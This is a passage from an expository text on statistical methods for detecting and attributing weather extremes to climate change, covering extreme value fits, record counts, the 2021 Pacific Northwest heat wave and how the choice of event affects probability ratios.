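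Moderate and extreme rain can also change differently. In projections for central Europe that Maraun describes, summer rain decreases on average while the heaviest summer downpours may increase, so using ordinary summer rain as a guide to floods there could give the wrong direction of change. Fischer reports that in climate models, the rarer a heavy rain day is, the more its frequency increases with warming. In *Detection and quantification of fraction of attributable risk of extremes* (2014), he and Knutti estimate that 2 °C of warming would make rain above the 99th percentile of daily precipitation 25 to 75 per cent more frequent worldwide, but they warn that such results are highly sensitive to the threshold. In these models, the less extreme heavy rain days at least show the right direction of change and give a lower limit for the increase in rarer ones. Using small accidents involving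 AI as a guide to catastrophes would require evidence that the two respond alike, or at least in the same direction.

A lower threshold provides more events and so reduces noise, but the added events are less like the ones of interest. De Haan and colleagues varied the number of events and looked for a range over which the estimate of c stayed roughly constant. They applied this method to 18 stations in Germany and the Netherlands from 1918 to 2007. At Eelde in the Netherlands, c was 1.0 over the whole period, which means that extreme daily rainfall became about 2.7 times as frequent. At Halle in Germany, c was −0.2, which means it became about 18 per cent less frequent. At Frankfurt they found no range over which the estimate was stable.

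Quantile regression uses all the data without assuming a shape for the distribution. Passow and Donner (2019), in *A Rigorous Statistical Assessment of Recent Trends in Intensity of Heavy Precipitation*, recommend it because analysing only the maximum of each month or year discards most of the record. To study the 99th percentile, the researcher fits a line to the daily rainfall totals, penalizing each millimetre a day is above the line 99 times as heavily as each millimetre a day is below it. The line with the smallest total penalty has about 1 per cent of days above it, and its slope is the trend in heavy rain.

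Passow and Donner applied this method to 2,342 German stations for 1951 to 2006 and found an overall increase in the intensity of heavy precipitation. An analysis of monthly maxima gave similar results. The method uses some 20,000 days per station, but only about 200 of them lie above the line for the 99th percentile. It also cannot estimate a trend in 100-year rainfall from 56 years of data, so researchers studying such events still have to assume how they relate to smaller ones.

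Maraun considers his emergence dates useful for damage that recurs often, as in farming, but not for designing structures to withstand a 100-year event, because a small shift can considerably change how often very rare events occur.

### Counting records

Record counting needs no threshold and no assumption about the shape of the distribution. In an unchanging climate, the hottest of the first n years is equally likely to be any of them. The probability that year n sets a new record is therefore 1/n. The first year is always a record, the second has a probability of one half, and the hundredth has a probability of 1 per cent. The expected number of records in a century is

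1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2

The number of records at one station in a century has a standard deviation of about 1.9. Even ten records would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time, so the test has little power at one station. A researcher can pool many stations, but correlation between them makes pooling less useful here too. Without a change in climate, 100 stations should have about 69 records in total in the second half of a century. The standard deviation of that total is about 8 if the stations are independent, so a count of 100 would be strong evidence of a change. It rises to about 27 if the stations' counts have a correlation of 0.1, and a count of 100 would then be unremarkable.

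The calculation requires independent years and measurements precise enough to avoid ties. Rounding to whole degrees can make a new record look like a repeat of an old one. The station also has to measure the same way throughout, since moving a thermometer to a warmer spot would produce a run of false records.

A surplus of hot records is evidence that the distribution has changed, but the cause could be a higher average or a wider spread. Comparing hot records with cold ones helps distinguish the two, since a higher average makes cold records rarer, while a wider spread makes both kinds more common.

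A researcher also cannot infer the size of the change directly from the number of records. After a century of observations, a sudden warming of 1.5 °C at the invented station would raise the chance of a record in the following year from about 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. But each new record is harder to beat, so if the warming then stopped, records would become rare again, even though the dangerous 37 °C days would still be more than six times as frequent as before the warming.

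## Tying extremes to a measured driver

Attribution researchers estimate how likely a dangerous day is now by fitting a curve to the yearly maxima, since a count of records does not show this. They let the curve shift with a covariate, a measured quantity such as global temperature. The fitted curve then gives the probability of an event at today's global temperature and at a pre-industrial one.

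### A curve that moves with global temperature

Most of these studies rely on the generalized extreme value distribution, which Min and colleagues used to convert rainfall maxima to probabilities. Just as the average of many independent values tends towards a bell curve, the largest of them tends towards this distribution as their number grows, if it tends towards any stable distribution at all.

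The curve's location, μ, is close to a typical year's maximum, σ is its spread, or scale, and ξ is its shape. A positive shape, which is usual for rainfall, gives a heavy tail. With a shape of zero, the probability falls exponentially, and a negative shape gives the curve an upper bound at μ − σ/ξ. With a location of 32 °C and a scale of 2 °C, the bound is 42 °C if the shape is −0.2 and 37 °C if it is −0.4.

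For heat, researchers usually let only the location move:

μ = μ₀ + αT

Here T is global temperature, often averaged over four years to reduce the influence of El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years. The slope, α, is how many degrees local extremes rise per degree of global warming. Haufs, Bücher and Schröter (2026), in *Evidence synthesis in probabilistic extreme event attribution*, call this the shift model. For heavy rain, researchers often use a scale model, which multiplies both the location and the scale by e^(αT). Downpours of every return period then grow by the same percentage, in line with the physics of water vapour. Both models hold the shape constant, so researchers need to estimate only four numbers.

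She chooses the four that make the observed maxima most probable. Suppose she gets a scale of 2 °C, a shape of −0.2, a slope of 1.5 and a location that has now reached 32 °C. The chance that a year reaches 38 °C is

1 − exp{−[1 − 0.2 × (38 − 32)/2]⁵} = 1 − exp(−0.4⁵) ≈ 0.0102

or once in 98 years. In a world 1.2 °C cooler, the location would be 30.2 °C and the same formula gives once in about 1,940 years. The probability ratio is therefore about 20.

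### Why one slope needs less data

Suppose global temperature, T, stays flat for 50 years and then rises steadily by 1 °C over the next 50. A researcher wants to know how much the typical yearly maximum at one place has risen in response. If she fits a single slope by ordinary regression of the yearly maximum on T, the variance of the estimated slope is σ² divided by the sum of the squared deviations of T from its mean, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. That sum is about 10.4, so the variance is about 0.096σ².

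She could instead compare the average of the first 50 years with that of the last 50. The difference has a variance of σ²/50 + σ²/50 = 0.04σ². But the driver averaged only half a degree higher in the second period, so she has to double the difference to get the effect of a full degree. Doubling it multiplies the variance by four, to 0.16σ², and she would need about two-thirds more data to match the regression. Letting the trend take a different level in every decade would be even less precise, because the change from the first decade to the last would depend on only 20 of the 100 years and have a variance of 0.2σ². The regression is more precise because the measured temperatures give the timing of the change, so she only has to estimate its size.

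The saving is larger for rare events, because fitting two periods separately also means estimating the shape twice. The standard error of a shape estimated from k values above a high threshold is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k. With 50 values and a true shape ξ of zero, this is 0.14, so an estimate anywhere from −0.28 to +0.28 would not be unusual. Two separate fits could easily have different shapes by chance, and a comparison of their 1,000-year events would mostly reflect that difference.

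Visser and Petersen (2012), in *Inferences on weather extremes and weather-related disasters*, fitted a freer trend, a flexible curve in time, to the hottest day of each year at De Bilt in the Netherlands. They assumed bell-shaped noise around the trend. The estimated return period of 35 °C fell from 420 years in 1951 to 62 in 1980 and 5.6 in 2010. The 420-year figure comes from a record of only 60 years, so it depends heavily on the assumed bell curve. They warn that more than one kind of distribution often fits the same data, and that the choice affects the return periods.

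### How the shape of the tail changes the result

For rare events, the generalized extreme value distribution is almost the same as a simpler expression, the generalized Pareto form:

P(X > x) ≈ [1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

Researchers also fit this form directly to all values above a high threshold. It shows how much a shift in typical events changes the probability of a rare one.

Let p be the probability of the rare event before the shift. The expression in square brackets then equals p^(−ξ). Raising the location by one scale unit, so that μ becomes μ + σ, subtracts ξ from the brackets. Dividing the new probability by the old one gives

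ratio = (1 − ξp^ξ)^(−1/ξ)

For a one-in-1,000 event and a shape of −0.2, p^ξ is 3.98 and the expression in brackets is 1.80, so the ratio, which is the fifth power of that expression, is about 19. As the shape approaches zero, the ratio approaches e, or 2.7, however rare the event. At a shape of +0.2, the ratio for the one-in-1,000 event is 1.3.

The next table compares this shift with two other changes to the curve, each made on its own. The last three columns show how many times more likely the one-in-1,000 event becomes.

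| Shape | Height of the event above the location | Location up by one scale unit | Scale up by 20% | Shape up by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.7 scale units | 19 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| 0 | 6.9 scale units | 2.7 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| +0.2 | 14.9 scale units | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 |

In the heavy tail, the one-in-1,000 event is so much larger than typical events that shifting the whole curve by one unit barely closes the gap. The same shift makes one-in-10 events about twice as frequent, but one-in-100,000 events only 1.1 times as frequent. A researcher who has measured a shift in typical events therefore knows little about how the largest ones have changed. The frequency of the largest events depends more on changes in the scale or shape. With a shape of +0.2, a 20 per cent increase in scale nearly doubles the frequency of one-in-1,000 events, and the factor rises towards 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, for even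 rarer events.

These changes are also harder to detect than a shift. An increase of 0.1 in the shape is smaller than the standard error from 50 values, so researchers usually look for it in simulations, which provide far more data. Robin and Ribes (2020), in *Nonstationary extreme value analysis for event attribution combining climate models and observations*, fitted curves to extreme heat in a set of climate models, and their tests suggested that both the location and the scale should vary. Meurer, Buschow and colleagues (2026), in *Non-stationary time series attribution for heatwaves over Europe*, used nine climate models, three of them with 50 runs each, and found a general shift in the temperature distribution but no other reliable signal, including in the shape. For European heat, a constant shape therefore looks reasonable, but a constant scale is more doubtful. Neither result applies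 to quantities with heavy tails, such as rainfall or the losses from disasters.

### The Pacific Northwest in 2021

The hardest test of the shift model so far has been the June 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, give the full analysis behind World Weather Attribution's estimates of a one-in-1,000-year event and a probability ratio of at least 150. They averaged daily maximum temperature over a region that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver, and took each year's highest value since 1950. The highest value before 2021 was 34.0 °C, and the 2021 value was 39.7 °C.

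The shift model fitted the data up to 2020 very well, with local extremes warming about twice as fast as the globe. The fitted shape parameter was about −0.4, which put the upper bound at 35.5 ± 1.3 °C. The heat that had just occurred was above this bound, so the fitted model gave it a probability of zero.

Researchers normally leave the event under study out of the fit. They choose a place because it has just had a disaster, so including the disaster would make such events look more common than they are. But leaving out the largest value on record can also make them look too rare. Philip and colleagues tried three approaches.

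| Data used in the fit | Shape | Return period in the climate of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2020 | About −0.4 | None, because the event exceeds the bound |
| Up to 2020, rejecting any curve with a bound below 39.7 °C | About −0.2 | At least 10,000 years |
| Up to and including 2021 | Between −0.5 and 0 | About 1,000 years, and at least 100 |

They considered none of these fully satisfactory and used the last one. Separate fits to stations in the three cities, also including 2021, gave return periods of 300 to 1,000 years, with lower limits of 40 to 70 years. Including a single summer in the fit can therefore change the estimated frequency from never to once in a few centuries.

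The probability ratio is no more stable. From observations alone, the best estimate was 390, with a confidence interval from 3.2 to infinity. The interval extends to infinity because a cooler climate lowers the distribution's upper bound, and once that bound drops below 39.7 °C, the counterfactual probability is zero. If the shape parameter were zero, which is at the edge of its confidence interval, there would be no upper bound. The estimated warming of 3.1 °C in the hottest days, with a scale of about 1.65 °C, would then multiply the probability by e^(3.1/1.65), or about 6.5. The claim that the event was virtually impossible without warming thus depends on the value of the shape parameter.

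Philip and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure of the original fit. The first is very bad luck. The heat covered about 1.5 per cent of the world's land, so a similar event could have happened in any of some 60 areas of that size. If each area has one every 1,000 years, one should occur somewhere in the world roughly every 15 years, which is not remarkable. But the 1,000-year estimate comes from the fit that includes the event. If the local return period is 10,000 years, one should occur somewhere in the world only about every 170 years.

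The second explanation is that processes combined in a new way, such as dry soil amplifying the heat, and produced an event from a different population, which would make earlier summers a poor guide to it. Bercos-Hickey and colleagues found some support for this. At many stations, the fit was acceptable without the 2021 data, but a standard test would reject it at the 5 per cent level once they were added. Philip and colleagues found that the soil was dry but not extremely so, and that the weather pattern was not exceptional enough to explain the heat by itself.

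Simulations lend more support to bad luck, though they disagree about how unlikely the heatwave was. Lucarini, Galfi and Riboldi (2022), in *Typicality of the 2021 Western North America Summer Heatwave*, used long runs of one climate model and concluded that natural variability could have produced the event, though this was unlikely, and that climate change had made it much more probable. McKinnon and Simpson searched a large ensemble for places where temperature varies much as it does in the Pacific Northwest, and found that events as far above average occurred there only about once in 100,000 years.

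### Adding covariates and neighbouring stations

Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, tried to repair the fit without using data from 2021. They analysed records from 1950 to 2020 at 438 stations in the American part of the region. They first fitted each station separately, with greenhouse gas forcing as the only covariate, and 38 per cent of stations recorded 2021 temperatures above their fitted bounds. They then improved the model step by step.

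| Model | Stations above their bound in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Each station separately, greenhouse gases only | 38% |
| Adding drought, El Niño and urbanization | 28% |
| Also making the parameters vary smoothly between places | 10.3% |
| Also allowing for heat waves that strike many stations at once | 3.4% |

Most of the improvement came from using data from neighbouring stations. A single 71-year record contains so little information about the shape that its fitted bound can easily be too low, but a smooth map of shapes draws on all the records. With the full model, greenhouse gases had made the heat at least three times as likely at most stations.

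There are reasons to be cautious about this repair. The data excluded Canada, where the heat was most intense. Zhang and colleagues also averaged their drought index over June to August, so its value for 2021 partly reflects the heat wave and was not available beforehand. Their counterfactual kept the 2021 drought and changed only the greenhouse gases, so if warming made the drought worse, their probability ratio leaves out that part of warming's effect. They also designed the model after seeing an event that fell outside the range of earlier models, so the next heat wave of this kind will be a fairer test.

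### Climate models as a prior

A short record can't determine the shape well, but climate models can give a plausible range for it before the researcher looks at the observations. Bayesian statisticians call this starting estimate a prior, and combining it with the data gives a posterior.

Suppose the shape estimated from a station's record is −0.4, with a standard error of 0.15, and the estimate from climate models is −0.2, with a standard error of 0.05. If both errors follow bell curves, the posterior shape is the average of the two estimates, weighted by one over their squared standard errors. The weights are 44 for the record and 400 for the models, which gives −0.22. The upper bound rises from 2.5 to about 4.5 scale units above the location. These numbers are invented, but they show how a prior based on climate models could keep researchers from calling a heat wave impossible on the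 basis of a few decades of mild summers.

Robin, Vrac and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian statistical method to estimate the climatology of extreme temperature*, do this for all the parameters together. They first fit a curve to each climate model's simulated extremes, letting the location and the logarithm of the scale change in proportion to average temperature. They then combine these fits into one prior, whose width reflects both the uncertainty within each model and the disagreement between models, and update it with observations. They applied the method to the hottest three days of each year across Europe. The observations covered 1940 to 2024 and the simulations covered 1850 to 2100, so the posterior also covers years without observations.

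An earlier version of the method, by Robin and Ribes, required a separate calculation for each scenario of future emissions. Each calculation gave a slightly different estimate of the counterfactual world without human influence, even though future emissions cannot affect that world. The new version handles all the scenarios together, so it gives only one estimate.

A prior can also carry information between places. In *A spatio-temporal statistical framework for heatwave attribution under climate change*, Gasser, Segers and Ragone (2026) use a prior that pulls the parameters at each point on the map towards those of its neighbours. They tested their approach on temperatures from a single climate model, simulated with and without human influence. A regression described ordinary summer days well but underestimated the upper tail, so they needed a separate extreme value model for the hottest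 days.

Any such prior may be wrong in ways that the observations are too few to correct. In the example above, the models have nine times the weight of the record. If the models all lacked a process that makes the worst heat waves hotter, decades of observations would barely change the result. Researchers can guard against this by checking how well the prior alone predicts records that were not used to build it, and by showing how much the conclusion changes when they widen the prior.

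### What can go wrong with the driver

The slope measures the effect of human-caused warming only if the covariate represents that warming. Sherman, Huybers and Tziperman (2023), in *On the attribution of weather events to climate change*, tested this by fitting the shift model to a pre-industrial simulation with constant forcing, where the true effect of human influence was zero. For heat extremes in Australia, the fitted slope was still well above zero. El Niño brings heat to Australia and also slightly raises global temperature, even when averaged over four years, so the regression matched large changes in local heat to tiny changes in the global average.

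The same error should be smaller in the real record, because global temperature has risen by much more than El Niño changes it. The fitted slope is roughly an average of the slope due to forcing and the slope due to natural variability, weighted by the variance in global temperature that each source causes. Suppose the forced slope is 1.5 and forcing contributes a standard deviation of 0.35 °C, while the natural slope is 5 and natural variability contributes 0.1 °C. The weights are then 0.1225 and 0.01, and the fitted slope is about 1.8, or 18 per cent too high. In a short record with little warming, the error could be far larger. Sherman and colleagues used only one climate model, and they acknowledge that World Weather Attribution also requires evidence from simulations before it attributes an event. Two later methods partly avoid the problem by changing the covariate. Robin and colleagues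 use the estimated response of temperature to forcings, and Zhang and colleagues use greenhouse gas forcing itself, with El Niño as a separate covariate.

Sherman and colleagues also recommend testing whether the data justify including a slope. The researcher fits the curve with and without the slope, and doubles the difference between the logarithms of the two likelihoods. If the slope is really zero, the result exceeds 3.8 only 5 per cent of the time. If a slope fails this test, they advise against using it to calculate the effect of climate change. For a drought in Madagascar, they found too few data for any meaningful attribution. The test is a useful warning, but someone who reports only the slopes that pass it will exaggerate the effect, as with any test with low statistical power. The test also cannot show that the driver is the right one, since a slope produced by El Niño can pass.

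Any other cause that changes steadily over the same decades will distort the slope. In eastern North America and parts of California, the hottest days have become cooler as the world has warmed. Philip and colleagues attribute this to irrigation and changes in land use and farming. A researcher who used global temperature as the only covariate would conclude that global warming makes heat waves there milder. Around Portland and Seattle the bias is probably in the opposite direction, because cities have grown around some of the stations. When Zhang and colleagues left urbanization out of their full model, the share of stations above their bound rose from 3.4 to 9.4 per cent. Researchers can add such causes as covariates if someone has measured them, but two causes that rise together are hard to separate. This would be a serious difficulty for AI, where many possible drivers have grown at the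 same time.

The relation between the driver and the extremes also has to stay the same outside the range of the data. Philip and colleagues estimate that with 2 °C of global warming, an event like that of 2021 would occur every 5 to 10 years instead of every 1,000. The hottest days would warm by only about another 1.3 °C, but when the shape parameter is negative, a small shift greatly changes the probability of events near the upper bound. If drier soils make the worst days warm faster than the rest, even that frequency could be too low. Nobody can check this using data from summers when the soils had not yet dried out.

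## Comparing the world with and without human influence

A curve fitted to observations gives the odds of an extreme in a cooler world only if the fitted relation also held in that world. Researchers can check the result by simulating the cooler world in climate models and counting its extremes. Event attribution studies, which estimate how much human influence changed the probability or severity of a single event, often combine the two methods.

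### From a storm to a published estimate

In September 2024 Storm Boris caused severe floods across central Europe and killed at least 27 people. Haufs and colleagues analysed its rainfall, largely following the steps in *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020), which describes the procedure behind World Weather Attribution's studies.

A disaster usually triggers such a study, and the researchers then have to represent it with a number they can calculate for every year. Haufs and colleagues averaged the rainfall over their study region, added it up over every four-day period and kept each year's largest total. They defined the event as a yearly maximum at least as large as the one from Boris. The definition has to include larger totals because the exact amount of rain that fell would almost never recur, with or without human influence.

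They next fitted an extreme value distribution to two sets of observations, 70 and 74 years long, with global temperature as the covariate. This gave the odds at the global temperature of 2024 and at a temperature 1.3 °C lower, which is roughly pre-industrial. They fitted the same kind of distribution to simulations from ten climate models, with up to 11 runs each. Before using a model, researchers normally check that its simulated rain or heat has a realistic seasonal cycle and spatial pattern, and that its fitted distribution resembles the one from observations.

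Some teams run large ensembles of simulations of the actual and counterfactual worlds and count the events in each. Counting requires no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it takes many more runs than fitting a curve.

Finally, the researchers combine the estimates from observations and models and report the result. Under the protocol, they also analyze who was exposed and vulnerable, since the same rain does more damage in some places than in others.

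### The European heat wave of 2003

The first event attribution study was *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, by Stott, Stone and Allen (2004). The heat wave killed tens of thousands of people, according to Christidis and colleagues in *Dramatically increasing chance of extremely hot summers since the 2003 European heatwave*.

Stott and colleagues studied the average summer temperature over a large part of continental Europe and the Mediterranean, not the hottest days. They calculated the probability that a summer would be more than 1.6 °C warmer than the 1961–1990 average. In records going back to 1851, only the summer of 2003 had passed that threshold.

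According to the IPCC (2007), they began with a detection and attribution analysis, which showed that human influence had likely warmed the region's summers and that natural forcings could not explain the change. They then used a single climate model, HadCM3, to estimate the probability of passing the threshold in the 1990s with and without human influence. Their best estimate was that human influence accounted for three-quarters of the risk, equivalent to a fourfold increase. Because both probabilities were uncertain, their main claim was more cautious. They were more than 90 per cent confident that the risk had at least doubled.

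The estimate applies only to average summer temperature over a very large area. Shorter and smaller heat waves depend more on local conditions such as dry soil, and require finer models to study. Stott and colleagues also assumed that warming had shifted the distribution of summer temperatures without widening it, as happened in their model. The IPCC cites some evidence that European summers had become slightly more variable since 1961, which could have raised the risk further. Slow changes in the Atlantic may also have contributed to the heat.

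### Necessary and sufficient causes

Let p₁ be the probability of an event in the actual world and p₀ its probability in the counterfactual world. The probability ratio is p₁/p₀. Stott and colleagues reported their result as the fraction of attributable risk,

FAR = 1 − p₀/p₁

If the event occurs in 40 of 1,000 actual-world runs and in 10 of 1,000 counterfactual runs, the probability ratio is 4 and the FAR is 0.75. About 10 of the 40 events would have been expected without human influence, and the other 30 are the excess due to it. The FAR can never exceed one, so large probability ratios give similar values, such as 0.9 for a ratio of 10 and 0.99 for a ratio of 100.

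Lawyers and philosophers distinguish between causes that are necessary for an event and causes that are sufficient for it. Li and Castro-Camilo, following Alexis Hannart and colleagues, express both ideas in terms of p₀ and p₁, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. The probability of necessary causation (PN) is the chance that an event that happened with human influence would not have happened without it. The probability of sufficient causation (PS) is the chance that adding human influence would produce the event in a case where it was absent and the event did not happen. The probability of necessary and sufficient causation (PNS) is the chance that the event happens with human influence but not without it. If human influence raises the probability of the event,

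PN = 1 − p₀/p₁

PS = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)

PNS = p₁ − p₀

(Li and Castro-Camilo print the fraction in PS upside down, which would make PS zero whenever human influence raised the probability.)

PN has the same formula as the FAR. The table gives all the measures for the example, first for an event in one particular year and then for at least one event in 50 years, assuming each climate stays constant and the years are independent.

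| Measure | Event in one year | At least one event in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with human influence | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Probability without it | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Probability ratio | 4 | 2.2 |
| Necessary causation | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Sufficient causation | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| Necessary and sufficient causation | 0.03 | 0.48 |

Human influence was probably necessary for the event in a particular year, but it was far from sufficient, since even with that influence the event happens in only 4 per cent of years. Over 50 years, human influence is much closer to sufficient and less clearly necessary. The probability of necessary causation for a single year is useful for deciding who is to blame for last year's flood, while the probabilities over 50 years are more useful for deciding whether to build a flood barrier.

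These formulas depend on several assumptions, most of which Li and Castro-Camilo list. The actual-world probability must describe the climate that occurred. One case must not affect another. Other influences on the event must not differ systematically between cases with and without human influence, unless the researcher has measured and allowed for them. Cases of both kinds must also be possible. Simulations meet most of these conditions by design, because researchers choose the forcing and run each simulation separately, but the simulated actual world may not match the real one. Observations come from a single planet with no recent years without human influence, so researchers must rely on earlier decades and assume that they have allowed for everything else that changed.

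The formula for PN also assumes that human influence never prevents an event that would otherwise have happened. This is doubtful for weather, because changing the climate also changes the timing and path of individual storms. If each of the 1,000 actual-world runs were paired with a counterfactual run, all ten counterfactual events might fall in pairs that also had an actual-world event. Human influence would then have been necessary for 30 of the 40 actual-world events, and PN would be 0.75. If all ten fell in other pairs, it would have been necessary for all 40. The FAR is therefore only a lower limit for PN, and in this example the upper limit is one.

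### How many runs are enough

The 40 and 10 events are subject to chance, like any count of rare events. Let a be the number of events in n actual-world runs and c the number in n counterfactual runs. The logarithm of the probability ratio then has a standard error of approximately

√(1/a + 1/c − 2/n)

which is √(1/40 + 1/10 − 2/1,000), or 0.35. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so the 95 per cent interval extends from 1.39 − 1.96 × 0.35 to 1.39 + 1.96 × 0.35. Converting these limits back to ratios gives about 2 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller count, so additional counterfactual runs reduce it more than additional actual-world runs do.

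| Runs in each world | Events in the actual world | Events in the counterfactual world | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 to 35 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 10 | 2 to 8 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 100 | 3.2 to 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 3.7 to 4.3 |

The formula is crude for counts as small as those in the first row, but that interval is clearly far too wide to be useful. A researcher with a century of observations would have much the same problem, even if she could observe the world without human influence.

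If the event never happens in the counterfactual runs, the estimated ratio is infinite, so the researcher can give only a lower limit. After 1,000 runs without an event, the 95 per cent upper limit on p₀ is 3/1,000. If p₁ is 0.04, the ratio is therefore at least about 13.

With tens of thousands of runs, researchers can often estimate very small probabilities by counting the runs in which the event occurs. *Quantile-based bias correction and uncertainty quantification of extreme event attribution statements* (2016) cites a 2011 study by Pall and colleagues as an example. With fewer runs, researchers usually fit an extreme value distribution to the simulated extremes, which is more precise than counting but brings back the assumptions about the tail.

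### Weather that could have happened

In 2017 Vikki Thompson and colleagues used archived forecasts as a source of extra runs that took little new computing. Forecasting centres test their systems by forecasting past years many times from slightly different starting conditions. Because weather is chaotic, each forecast soon departs from what happened and simulates a season that could have occurred but did not.

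Thompson and colleagues studied rainfall in England and Wales after record winter rain in 2013–14 flooded the Thames valley. They searched well over a thousand simulated winters for months wetter than any on record, after checking that the simulated rainfall had realistic statistics. They estimated a 7 per cent chance each winter of breaking the monthly rainfall record in south-east England, and a 34 per cent chance of breaking a record in at least one of the regions they studied. The floods had no precedent in the observations, but planners with these simulations could have known that they were possible.

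All these winters were simulated for the actual world, with human influence, so they show the present risk but not the human contribution to it. They also start from the ocean conditions of only a few decades. If the ocean can enter a state that did not occur in those decades, the archive may contain too few examples of the weather that state would cause.

Researchers can also save computing time with rare event sampling. The computer periodically copies the runs that are heading towards an extreme and drops some of the others, then corrects the probabilities for this selection. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) applies this method to simulated summers. All the runs begin the season in the same state, so a return period of 1,000 years means that the event would occur, on average, in one of every 1,000 summers that began in that state. To get an ordinary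 return period, researchers would have to start the runs earlier in spring, so that the summer weather no longer depended on the starting state.

### Errors that more runs do not reduce

The interval of 3.7 to 4.3 from 100,000 runs covers sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from chance, but not model error, which every run repeats.

In 2016 Omar Bellprat and Francisco Doblas-Reyes argued that unreliable models tend to overstate the risk attributable to climate change. A model is reliable if events it gives a 10 per cent probability happen about 10 per cent of the time. Using artificial simulations whose reliability they could vary, they found that ensembles with too little variability exaggerate the attributable risk.

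At the invented weather station, where the standard deviation is 2 °C, 1.5 °C of warming made years that reach 37 °C about 6.5 times as frequent. If a model has the correct averages but a standard deviation of only 1.5 °C, 37 °C is much further out in the tail, and the same warming makes it 23 times as frequent. A model with too much variability would underestimate the increase. With a standard deviation of 2.5 °C, the ratio would be only about 3.5. Bellprat and Doblas-Reyes considered too little variability the usual problem and recommended that researchers calibrate their ensembles against observations, as weather forecasters do.

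*Quantile-based bias correction* describes a way to correct some of these errors. The researcher first uses observations to estimate how likely the event is today (4 per cent a year at the invented station). She then finds the temperature that the model's actual-world runs exceed in 4 per cent of years, and calculates how often its counterfactual runs exceed that temperature. If the model is 2 °C too cold in both worlds, this method removes the error completely.

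The correction works less well for the model with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. Its actual-world runs exceed 36.1 °C 4 per cent of the time and its counterfactual runs 0.3 per cent of the time, a ratio of 13. The corrected model matches today's probability exactly, but its ratio is still twice the true one, so a good match after correction is poor evidence that the model is sound.

Models can also understate the human contribution to an extreme event. Mann told Inside Climate News that they "almost certainly" do so for persistent summer extremes. The direction of the error probably depends on the kind of event, so a single correction would not work for all studies.

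Some researchers use machine learning for events that are too complex or take too much computing to simulate in the usual way. Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025), in *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, tested this approach on California wildfires from 2003 to 2020. Estimates for individual fires depended heavily on the algorithm's design. A good Brier score, a common measure of the accuracy of predicted probabilities, did not reliably indicate a small error in attribution. Predictions were also substantially worse when the climate differed from the one in the training data. This is a serious weakness because attribution always requires predicting what would happen in a different climate. Chou and colleagues recommend combining estimates over many fires and testing explicitly how far the two climates differ.

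### The choice of event

The probability ratio also depends on how researchers define the event. In *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution*, van Oldenborgh, van der Wiel and colleagues (2021) describe an event definition as specifying properties such as area, duration and magnitude. Two teams can choose these differently for the same disaster and get very different ratios without either making a mistake.

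Suppose one team studies the hottest day at the invented station and another studies the average summer temperature of the surrounding region. Both quantities have warmed by 1.5 °C, but the regional average has a standard deviation of only 1 °C. For an event that would occur on average once every 160 years without human influence, the ratio is about 6.5 at the station and about 26 for the region. The regional ratio is higher because averaging removes much of the noise without reducing the warming. Stott and colleagues averaged over a whole summer and much of a continent, so their ratio would not apply to a three-day heat wave in Paris.

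The area a study averages over also affects the return period. *Climate extreme event attribution using multivariate peaks-over-thresholds modeling and counterfactual theory* (Kiriliouk and Naveau, 2019) shows that this effect depends on how closely the weather at different places is linked. Suppose a study averages the rainfall of two towns that have the same 100-year rainfall. If heavy rain always strikes both towns equally, the average reaches that level once in 100 years. If the towns are independent and their rainfall has an exponential tail, the average reaches it about once in 980 years.

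Researchers have some freedom to make an event look exceptional through their choice of area and duration. Someone who draws the boundary tightly around the heaviest rain and picks the number of days with the most remarkable total will get a longer return period than someone who chose both in advance. It is sensible to base the area and duration on what caused the damage, such as the river basin that flooded and the time its rivers take to rise, and to report how the result changes under other reasonable definitions. The result is then relevant to the people affected, though some arbitrariness remains.

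### Studying an event because it just happened

Rapid studies begin just after an extreme, so researchers must choose whether to include that event in the fit, as with the Pacific Northwest heat of 2021. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues used to leave the event out, but now consider it acceptable to include it if the event definition does not depend on it.

Miralles and Davison (2023) show in *Timing and spatial selection bias in rapid extreme event attribution* that this condition is not enough, because the event still determined when the record ended. An ordinary fit is therefore biased whether it includes the event or leaves it out.

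Their solution is to build the reason for stopping into the fit. Suppose a study starts in the first year, T, in which the maximum exceeds a level η. Let f(x) be the probability density of a maximum of size x, and F(η) the probability that a year stays below η. The likelihood of the record, given that it ended this way, is the product of

f(x)/F(η) for every year before T

and

f(x)/[1 − F(η)] for year T

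The researcher chooses the curve that maximizes this product. Dividing by F(η) accounts for the earlier years having to be below η, and dividing by 1 − F(η) accounts for the last year having to be above it.

Miralles and Davison tested this on simulated 200-year records with a heavy tail, in which only the last value exceeded η. They estimated the 200-year return level, which is the size exceeded on average once every 200 years. An ordinary fit that included the last event overestimated this level, and the error was larger when the event that triggered the study was rarer. The new method reduced the error considerably.

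The return period of the triggering event was much harder to estimate, and the estimates varied enormously between simulated records whichever method the researchers used. Leaving out the event and still dividing by F(η) for the earlier years gave the most consistent results. A headline such as "a one-in-400-year flood" therefore deserves little trust when it is based on a single record that ends with the flood.

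In practice, nobody writes down η in advance. Miralles and Davison suggest inferring it from what researchers have called extreme before, such as a yearly maximum in India at least 4 °C above average, and checking how much the result changes under other plausible rules. They concede that a watertight answer seems out of reach.

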